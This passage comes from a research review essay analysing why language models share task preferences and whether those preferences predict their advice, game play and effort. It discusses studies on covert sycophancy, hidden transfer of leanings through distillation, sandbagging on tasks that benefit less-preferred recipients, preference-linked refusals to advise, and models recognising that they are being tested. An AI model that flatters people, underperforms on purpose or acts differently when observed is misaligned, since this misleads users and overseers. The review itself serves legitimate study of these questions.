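The main objection comes from the same experiments. If WildChat and Alpaca produce different values in the same base model, post-training should make companies' models differ unless their data have similar leanings. Companies publish little about that data, so outsiders can't check how similar it is. One possible common factor is the reward. Wang and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues as arguing that current training on human feedback penalises diversity and rewards consensus answers. That could make models' answers more alike in general, but it doesn't explain why models would prefer reflective questions to practical ones.

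The explanation could still hold, because the effect on uncovered questions suggests that post-training can create leanings on subjects it never mentions. But Liu and colleagues' uncovered questions came from the same surveys as the covered ones, and a group's answers to one political question often predict its answers to another. The link between training on helpful answers and a preference for essays about silence is much less direct.

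### A shared assistant character

The assistant's character might supply that step. A pre-trained model can continue a text in the voice of a surgeon, a teenager or a villain. On this view, post-training makes one character, the helpful assistant, the default, and that character has preferences that nobody rewarded directly. If the stories and essays in the training text tend to present a thoughtful AI as curious about its own mind and bored by drudgery, a model that plays a thoughtful AI might show the same preferences.

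One of the personas that Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma is Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. Its prompt describes it as drawn to philosophical reflection and diminished by rote formatting, which is close to what Wang and colleagues call leisure-seeking and tedium aversion. Gilg and colleagues wrote these tastes into the prompt, so the tastes are not a discovery about models. The prompt does show that someone describing such a character naturally gives it both tastes.

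The main evidence from this study comes from probes that predict task scores from a model's internal activity. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Gemma's choices as an ordinary assistant, then tested it while the model played six other personas. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, it should predict another persona's choices no better than the assistant's own task scores do. The assistant's scores correlate with the evil persona's at −0.15, but the probe's predictions correlated with the evil persona's scores at 0.24. When the researchers trained a probe on each of the seven personas and tested it on the other six, it beat the equivalent baseline in all 42 combinations.

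They also changed Gemma's choices directly. As the model read two tasks, they added the probe's direction to its internal activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. At the strongest setting, Gemma chose the favoured task about 99% of the time, and about 1% when they reversed the signs. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The direction they found in the assistant also worked on the other personas, moving their choices from about 5% to about 95% on average.

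Gemma therefore seems to use some of the same internal machinery to value tasks whichever character it plays, while the character determines much of what it values. For example, the researchers supplied the start of a reply that carried out either a harmful request or a harmless one. The probe rated the harmless version 4.52 higher under the ordinary assistant, but the harmful version 1.15 higher under the evil persona. Changing the prompt reversed the rating even though the model's pre-training and weights were the same. This counts against the simplest form of the pre-training explanation, in which the training text fixes a model's preferences as well as its knowledge.

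The evidence is weaker outside Gemma. Steering did not work in the larger Qwen model, and a probe trained on either the ordinary Qwen assistant or a version fine-tuned to be a sadist predicted essentially nothing about the other. Probes did transfer to 11 fine-tuned characters in a small Llama model. The researchers suggest that small models may have to represent different personas' preferences in a shared space, while larger models can represent them separately.

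A larger gap is that each of these comparisons is within a single model. They show that character affects preference, but not that the assistants from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are similar characters. Gilg and colleagues cite Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), who identify an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's internal activity associated with its default persona. This axis could help close the gap if a model's position along it predicted its task preferences, and did so in the same way for models from different companies.

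Saying that a model's preferences come from "the assistant's character" is circular if that character means whatever the model does by default. A better test would be to give models from several companies the same new persona, such as a bored night-shift clerk, without mentioning any preferences. If character drives preferences, the models' rankings should all change in similar ways.

### Competence

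Models might also choose what they have learned to do well. Wang and colleagues find it unsurprising that models favour coding tasks, because developers have trained them extensively in coding environments, where software can check answers and give rewards automatically. They ask why models also favour explaining concepts over the Quora questions closest to coding. That preference is only weak evidence against the competence explanation, since models are good at explaining concepts too, and a troubleshooting question on Quora may have little to do with programming.

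If models choose tasks because they are good at them, each model's preferences should follow its own success rates. The job-task results give this little support, since models tend to avoid retail work that the strongest of them do well. In persona experiments, Gilg and colleagues found that telling a model it adores cheese makes it choose tasks about cheese more often, presumably without making it better at them. Training can also change a model's preferences independently of its competence. Liu and colleagues trained models to have opposite political leanings and found that their general performance did not change systematically with the mixture of opinions.

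These results show that preferences can change while ability stays the same, but ability could still influence preferences when nothing else intervenes. Political opinions are also a poor test, because giving the Democratic answer takes no skill.

A weaker version of the explanation is that practising one kind of task many thousands of times might make a model more likely to choose it, whether or not the model expects to succeed. The existing evidence hardly bears on this version. Someone could test it by training one copy of an open model on real-estate paperwork until it improved, and another copy on the same amount of unrelated work. If only the first copy then chose real estate more often, its training on the task would be responsible. A third copy could practise the same paperwork with the answers shuffled, so that it became familiar with the work but not good at it. If this copy also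 chose real estate more often, familiarity would be a better explanation than skill.

### Training on other models' outputs

Developers often train a model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Text written by models also spreads across the web and can end up in later pre-training data. Either route could pass preferences from one company's models to another's.

Some of this transfer is easy to see. Bhatia and colleagues think their WildChat models became neutral by imitating the dataset's answers, which came from GPT-3.5 and tended to avoid taking sides. Training on R1's answers may likewise explain the different source preferences that Khan, Amani and colleagues found between DeepSeek's and Meta's versions of one Llama model.

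Liu and colleagues found a much less visible form. They picked pairs of Llama 3.1 8B models that they had trained to lean towards opposite groups, such as Democrats and Republicans. Each of these "teachers" answered 5,000 questions from each of three standard test sets, covering common-sense puzzles, general knowledge and school mathematics. None of the questions asked for an opinion. The researchers trained smaller "student" models on the answers and measured

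preference gap = agreement of first student − agreement of second student

where the first student learned from the teacher that leaned towards group 1, and the second from the teacher that leaned towards group 2. If the answers carried no trace of the teachers' leanings, the gap would be around zero. It was positive whether the researchers grouped the results by the teacher's training method, the type of group, the student or the test set.

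Two of the three students came from other model families, Alibaba's Qwen and the open OLMo series. That matters because models from different companies share the preferences. The transfer was weakest in the Qwen student. Transfer also occurred with worked answers to mathematics problems, so it can't depend only on the students copying a tendency to choose certain option numbers. It isn't clear what in those answers transmits the leaning.

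The experiment shows that this kind of transfer is possible, but not how often it happens in practice. The researchers deliberately gave the teachers strong leanings, and the students had at most 3 billion parameters. A mild preference for one sort of Quora question might not survive the same process, especially if the student then went through a company's full post-training.

Distillation also can't explain where a preference originally came from, because the first teacher must have acquired it some other way. But it could explain why a preference that arose by chance in one popular model later appeared in many others. If preferences spread this way, models should agree most with the models whose outputs they learned from. Comparing known teacher–student pairs with unrelated pairs of similar capability could test this.

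### The argument that many preferences are emergent

Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found are emergent, by which they mean that training objectives don't easily explain them. (Mazeika and colleagues use the same word mainly for values that appear as models become larger.) The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models avoid tedious work, favour leisure questions, avoid questions with unwelcome honest answers, and avoid real-estate and retail tasks.
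2. If training objectives explained these preferences, the preferences would serve what developers train for, such as helpfulness and honesty, or what they can sell.
3. The preferences don't serve those ends. Customers want AI to take over tedious work, abstract reflection has little to do with the rewards used in post-training, a helpful and honest model would not avoid unwelcome truths, and nobody has an evident reason to train models to avoid real estate.
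4. Training objectives therefore don't explain the preferences.

Wang and colleagues go on to suggest that models have "private" preferences, in roughly the way that individual people do.

The first premise rests on the experiments, whose labels and controls leave some room for doubt, especially about covert sycophancy and job sectors. The third premise is fairly convincing as a claim about what developers want, since a company is unlikely to decide that its product should prefer writing about fungi to fixing a printer.

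The second premise is the weak one. Training often produces behaviour its designers did not intend, because a model learns whatever earns the reward, along with whatever happens to come with it. Tedium aversion could be such a side effect if rewards for fully correct answers taught models that short lists are safer. Covert sycophancy is an even clearer case. It is one of Wang and colleagues' main examples, and they themselves suggest that it comes from training on human feedback, even though it works against the aims of helpfulness and honesty.

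The real-estate example has a different weakness. Wang and colleagues say that the aversion has no obvious root in training, but it could still have come from training in a way that is hard to see. In Liu and colleagues' distillation experiment, someone who inspected the students' training data would have found only school mathematics or common-sense puzzles, with nothing about politics. They might have concluded that the students' political leanings were emergent, but the teachers' answers had caused them.

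The comparison with private human tastes also fits poorly with the study's other main finding, that models share many of their preferences. It makes sense to treat people's tastes as their own when one person likes fungi and another likes spreadsheets. But nearly all of the 20 products, from ten companies, put the same category first, so a common cause seems more likely. The most obvious candidates are what the companies share, such as training text, methods and each other's outputs. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences that stayed the same across all of a model's personas and found no clear sign of them, which is a further reason for caution about attributing private preferences to the model rather than to a character it plays.

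Comparing assistant models with their base versions could answer part of the question by showing which preferences come from pre-training. Wang and colleagues say they could not test this because they had no access to base models, and they list this as a limitation. But the comparison looks possible for some of their 20 models. For example, they tested the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B, and Liu and colleagues used the base version of the same model.

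Measuring preferences in a base model is the harder problem, because a base model continues text and doesn't reliably follow an instruction to choose A or B. Liu and colleagues did not score their base models, and they began every training sequence with supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to answer with an option number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), which studies how preferences pass between models through seemingly unrelated data, avoids the problem by using unfinished sentences. The researchers give the base model 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" and average the probability it assigns to each animal as the next word.

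The same method could work for tasks, with openings such as "The kind of question I most enjoy answering is about". Each opening would need to be tested in several contexts, because a base model may complete it as a Quora user, a teacher or an AI. If the preference for reflective subjects appeared in every context, pre-training would be the likely source. If it appeared only when the text presented the speaker as an AI, the assistant's character would be a better explanation. If it did not appear at all, post-training would have to be the source.

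Whichever result came out, the preference would still come from some stage of training, as nearly everything a model does must. "Emergent" is therefore best understood to mean that developers didn't intend the preference, and Wang and colleagues are probably right that at least some of these preferences are emergent in that sense. This finding is useful because it means you can't learn everything a company's models prefer by reading its training goals.

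### What each explanation predicts

The explanations overlap but predict different results for base models, existing models given a new persona, and models trained on separate data.

| Explanation | Base models | The same model in a new persona | Models trained on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping pre-training data | Already share the preferences | Preferences change little | Agree less if their pre-training text differs, even after the same post-training |
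| Similar post-training | Lack the shared preferences | Trained preferences mostly persist unless the persona conflicts with them | Agree if their post-training is similar, whatever text came before |
| Shared assistant character | Show the preferences mainly when the text presents an AI assistant | Preferences change to suit the persona, in similar ways across companies | Agree if both learned a similar idea of an AI assistant |
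| Competence | Favour what they can already do well | Preferences stay the same unless the persona affects ability | Agree about tasks that both do well |
| Other models' outputs | Share the preferences only if their text includes enough model-written material | No clear prediction | Agree less if neither learned from the other or from a common source |

So far, only the persona column has much evidence. The large changes that Gilg and colleagues found support the character explanation over the simplest versions of the pre-training and competence explanations, but several of their prompts told the model what to like. Prompts that describe a persona without stating its tastes would be a fairer test.

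To test whether shared preferences come mainly from pre-training text or from post-training, a researcher could pre-train two small models on separate sets of text, with no overlap and nothing written by a model, then give copies of each two different kinds of post-training, producing four assistants. If assistants with the same post-training agreed more than those with the same pre-training, post-training would be the main cause. The opposite result would mean the text was the main cause. Small models may have only weak preferences, however, so the experiment might need larger models, which would make it expensive.

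## Whether measured preferences predict what models do

If a model's preferences appeared only in forced choices, the claim that they strengthen with capability would apply to little beyond that kind of test. Researchers have therefore tested whether measured preferences predict what a model chooses in another setting, what it advises a user to do, and how hard it works. They have predicted advice best and effort worst.

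### Predicting another choice

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which one painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum they would save from a fire. The largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Across models, the share of such answers had a correlation of 0.87 with MMLU scores.

This shows that the utilities predict something beyond choices between A and B. But the choices are hypothetical, so the test uses one stated choice to predict another. The two answers could also match for a reason unrelated to preference. A model might pick a painting in most forced choices and also name it first because it is famous, much as it says "hammer" when asked to name a tool.

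Measurement noise could also produce the trend with capability. Suppose every model always names its true favourite, but the fitted utilities identify that favourite only 40% of the time for a weak model and 70% for a strong one. The measured share of answers that match the fitted utilities would rise from 40% to 70%, even though both models follow their preferences perfectly.

Economic games are a more demanding test, because a model's own gain can conflict with other things it appears to value. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts fitted preferences to the answers that Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B gave on their fifteen choice tests, and separately to the same models' moves in three games. In each game, the model and a scripted partner receive 10 tokens per round, and the prompt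 states the partner's rule. In one game they contribute to a public good, in another they pay to avoid a shared loss, and in the third they draw on a resource that can run out.

Leaving out inequality and the environment, which the full formula also includes, the value of an outcome to the model is

V = (1 − a)X + aY

where X is the model's own payoff, Y is the partner's, and a is the weight on the partner. Suppose that each token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to the model and 0.8 to its partner. Contributing all 10 tokens costs the model 4 and gives the partner 8. If a is 0.5, contributing changes the value by 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 8 = +2, so the model should contribute. If a is 0, the change is −4, and the model should keep its tokens.

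On the choice tests, all three models weighted the two payoffs about equally, but in every game the fitted weight on the partner was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, although it didn't always disappear. Abels and colleagues used the choice tests to predict moves in the final round, when there are no later rounds to plan for. In all three games, the models earned more for themselves than predicted.

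A statistical model fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others, so the language models' behaviour was not random. But the choice tests measured something different from what guided that behaviour. This may be because a question about sharing money resembles a test of character, while a game with stated payoffs and a known opponent resembles a maths problem. The tokens were worth nothing in either case, so the games are not clearly a better guide to what a language model would do with real money.

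Preferences set by explicit instructions carried over to the games better than default preferences did. When the researchers told models which outcomes to value, the fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.83 on the choice tests and between 0.87 and 0.92 in the games. But models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.95 on the choice tests and 0.42 in the shared-resource game.

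### Predicting advice

The most direct study of advice is *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The researchers tested five frontier models from two providers, which they do not name. They measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about all 2,556 pairs. In separate conversations, they asked which of two recipients a user should donate to and how to divide $100,000 among 36 of them. They also counted how often a model refused before it gave usable advice. The table shows how well the pairwise preferences predicted each result.

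| What the preferences predicted | Rank correlation across the five models |
|---|---|
| The model's own ranking of 36 recipients | 0.91 to 0.92 |
| Advice on which of two recipients to support | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Division of $100,000 | 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusals to advise (more for less-preferred recipients) | 0.57 to 0.83 |

No prompt told the models to act on their preferences. However, the advice prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective, and Slama and colleagues note that this may have given the models implicit permission to act on them.

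The correlation for pairwise advice is so high that the two questions may measure the same thing. A model asked which of two charities it prefers may answer by judging which does more good, and it would give a user the same judgement. In that case, the preference doesn't influence the advice, because both come from one opinion about the charities. The practical consequence for the user is the same, however. If a model ranks people of one nationality above another in forced choices, a similar ranking could affect its recommendations whether or not the model has real preferences.

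The refusals are more informative because declining to answer is a different behaviour from ranking. Models refused most often when they ranked both recipients low, and more often than the separate effects of the two low ranks would predict. Three models called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals involving the most-preferred quarter of recipients. For the least-preferred quarter, they did so in 51% to 61% of refusals and appealed to neutrality more often.

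Controversy could still explain part of this pattern, since a divisive organisation might both rank low and make a model cautious. A simple check would be to predict each model's refusals from the other models' preferences. If these predicted refusals as well as the model's own preferences do, the cause would probably be a feature of the organisations that affects all the models.

### Predicting effort

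Slama and colleagues also tested whether models do better work when a preferred recipient benefits. They were concerned about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A model could hardly sandbag in pursuit of its preferences if those preferences never affected its performance. They didn't measure sandbagging itself.

The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages from BoolQ, a reading test. The prompt described the user as a competitor who would donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when the winnings would go to recipients they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. One showed a weak tendency in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear relationship.

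Even the model with a correlation of 0.64 performed almost equally well for all recipients. Its accuracy ranged from 88.9% to 89.5%, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. The correlation doesn't show how small this difference is because it depends only on the order of the recipients.

Slama and colleagues found no significant difference in performance on harder tasks that required tools when they compared each model's five most-preferred recipients with its five least-preferred. They used 53 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 16 from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and ran each task five times per recipient. By a rough calculation, if a model solved half of the tasks, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 percentage points for GAIA and 7 for Cybench. An effect as small as the one on BoolQ would have been too small to detect.

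Wang and colleagues cite this study when suggesting that models may put less effort into less preferred tasks. The results only slightly support this, and they concern who benefits from a task rather than the task itself. A model might work equally hard for any charity and still carelessly answer a question it would have avoided.

Zhou and Ackerman looked for an effect on quality in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, in four domains. Three were about saving lives, classified by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth was about government policies. The utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard.

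The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, "the sponsor will fund the following", then named an outcome from the top or bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the prompt had promised. The table shows the results, excluding ties, and comparisons that Zhou and Ackerman ran to check whether the method could detect a difference.

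| First prompt against second prompt | First entry judged better | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| High-utility outcome against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7% to 51.4% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
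| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The high-utility outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing essays changed this. The effort instruction shows that the models could have written better entries and that the judges would have noticed.

*Value Leakage* (2026) provides some evidence that measured preferences do predict behaviour. One of its experiments measured persistence instead of quality. Models had to send bitcoin to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and the researchers counted the attempts before each model gave up. All the models tried harder for some recipients than for others, and their persistence correlated with how much they said they liked a donation to each one. The researchers excluded outright refusals, but a model that distrusted a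 recipient might still have made one or two attempts and stopped, which would be closer to the refusals in the donation study than to working harder for a favourite. GPT-5.5 also made fewer attempts when it could choose the recipient itself than for many recipients the researchers chose, which is odd if liking drives persistence.

### Whether a promised outcome is a fair incentive

In the competition prompt, a sponsor will save a thousand people if a short essay wins. The model has no reason to believe this and no way to check it. A person who doubted the prize would not work harder for it either, however much they valued those lives.

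Zhou and Ackerman's best evidence that models took the promise of funding seriously is that entries were worse when the prompt promised to fund something harmful. But training against helping with harm could make a model hold back when it reads about a harmful cause, even if it doesn't believe the money exists. The result therefore shows that the promise affected what the models wrote, but not that they took it seriously.

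The high-utility and low-utility outcomes may also have been too similar. In three of the four domains, even the low-utility outcome saves someone or something. A person who prefers elephants to cockroaches might write equally well for either cause, especially if they always try to do good work. But the prospect of saving lives also didn't improve the work compared with promising no outcome, which partly answers this objection.

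Readers raised the problem of realism in the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study. One of the researchers replied that a more elaborate scenario could reveal what the experimenters wanted, and that the models would notice. A reward that the experimenter can deliver within the conversation would avoid some of this difficulty. For example, a researcher could promise a model that if it converts 80 temperatures without a mistake, its next task will be the essay on fungi instead of another list, and then keep the promise. After a few rounds, the model would have evidence that the offer was real. If it still made as many mistakes as when the next task was always another list, the null result would be much harder to dismiss.

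Zhou and Ackerman suggest that seemingly misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern if they don't motivate models. Preferences don't motivate models to put in more effort, but they closely match the advice models give, so they could still be a safety concern.

### Whether the link changes with capability

Of these studies, only Mazeika and colleagues' test of open-ended choices reports how the link changes with capability.

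Slama and colleagues leave open whether larger models act on their preferences more. They say that greater coherence might lead models to do so, or that larger models might have more coherent preferences without acting on them any more than smaller ones do. Readers can't check their results for a trend because the models are anonymous. Zhou and Ackerman tested models ranging from Qwen3.5 9B to much stronger systems, though not the latest frontier models, and none responded to the incentives. The three models in the economic games are too few and too similar in size to show a trend.

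Wang and colleagues make a related claim, that more capable models "invest greater effort" in tasks they seek out. In their tests, more capable models wrote somewhat longer free essays (r = 0.43, p = 0.06) and used more turns in the free sessions (r = 0.66), while the length of answers to Quora questions hardly changed with capability (r = 0.07). The contrast is suggestive, but a model that can use its tools will naturally do more with them, and the researchers did not check whether models put more work into the questions they prefer.

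Researchers could use the Quora questions to test whether preference predicts effort. Each of the 20 models would answer every question, one at a time and without a choice of question, and blind judges would compare the answers. Because some questions are harder than others, the judges should compare answers to the same question from pairs of models whose preferences for it differ. If the model with the stronger preference usually writes the better answer, relative to its own average quality, preference predicts effort. Repeating the comparison at different levels of capability would show whether the link strengthens as capability rises.

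### Awareness of being tested

A model may behave differently when it recognises an experiment than when it believes a user needs help. This could distort the measured preferences, the behaviour they are meant to predict, or both. Slama and colleagues list this possibility as a limitation and say its effect on their results is unclear.

Wang and colleagues worry less that recognizing a test would change a model's choices in their own experiments, because the model must do whichever task it chooses and few of the pairs have an obvious right answer. Refusing to help with a bomb is clearly the right answer in a safety test, but there is no clear right choice between explaining inflation and fixing a printer.

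For many of the pairs, the lack of a right answer is a good defence against the concern that awareness of being studied changes a model's choices. It is less persuasive for obscene or risky questions, where a model can easily predict what a well-behaved assistant would pick. It also addresses only one way that awareness could affect choices. Even when neither option is "right", a model that infers that researchers are studying its tastes might choose the reflective question because an interesting AI would choose it. This would be most likely with leisure questions.

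To check whether awareness of being tested explains the ranking of categories, researchers could hide the choice in an ordinary request. A user might paste in two questions, say there is only time for one answer and let the model choose. If the ranking stayed the same, awareness of being tested would be a poor explanation for it. The result would also show whether these preferences affect real conversations, where users seldom ask a model which question it prefers.
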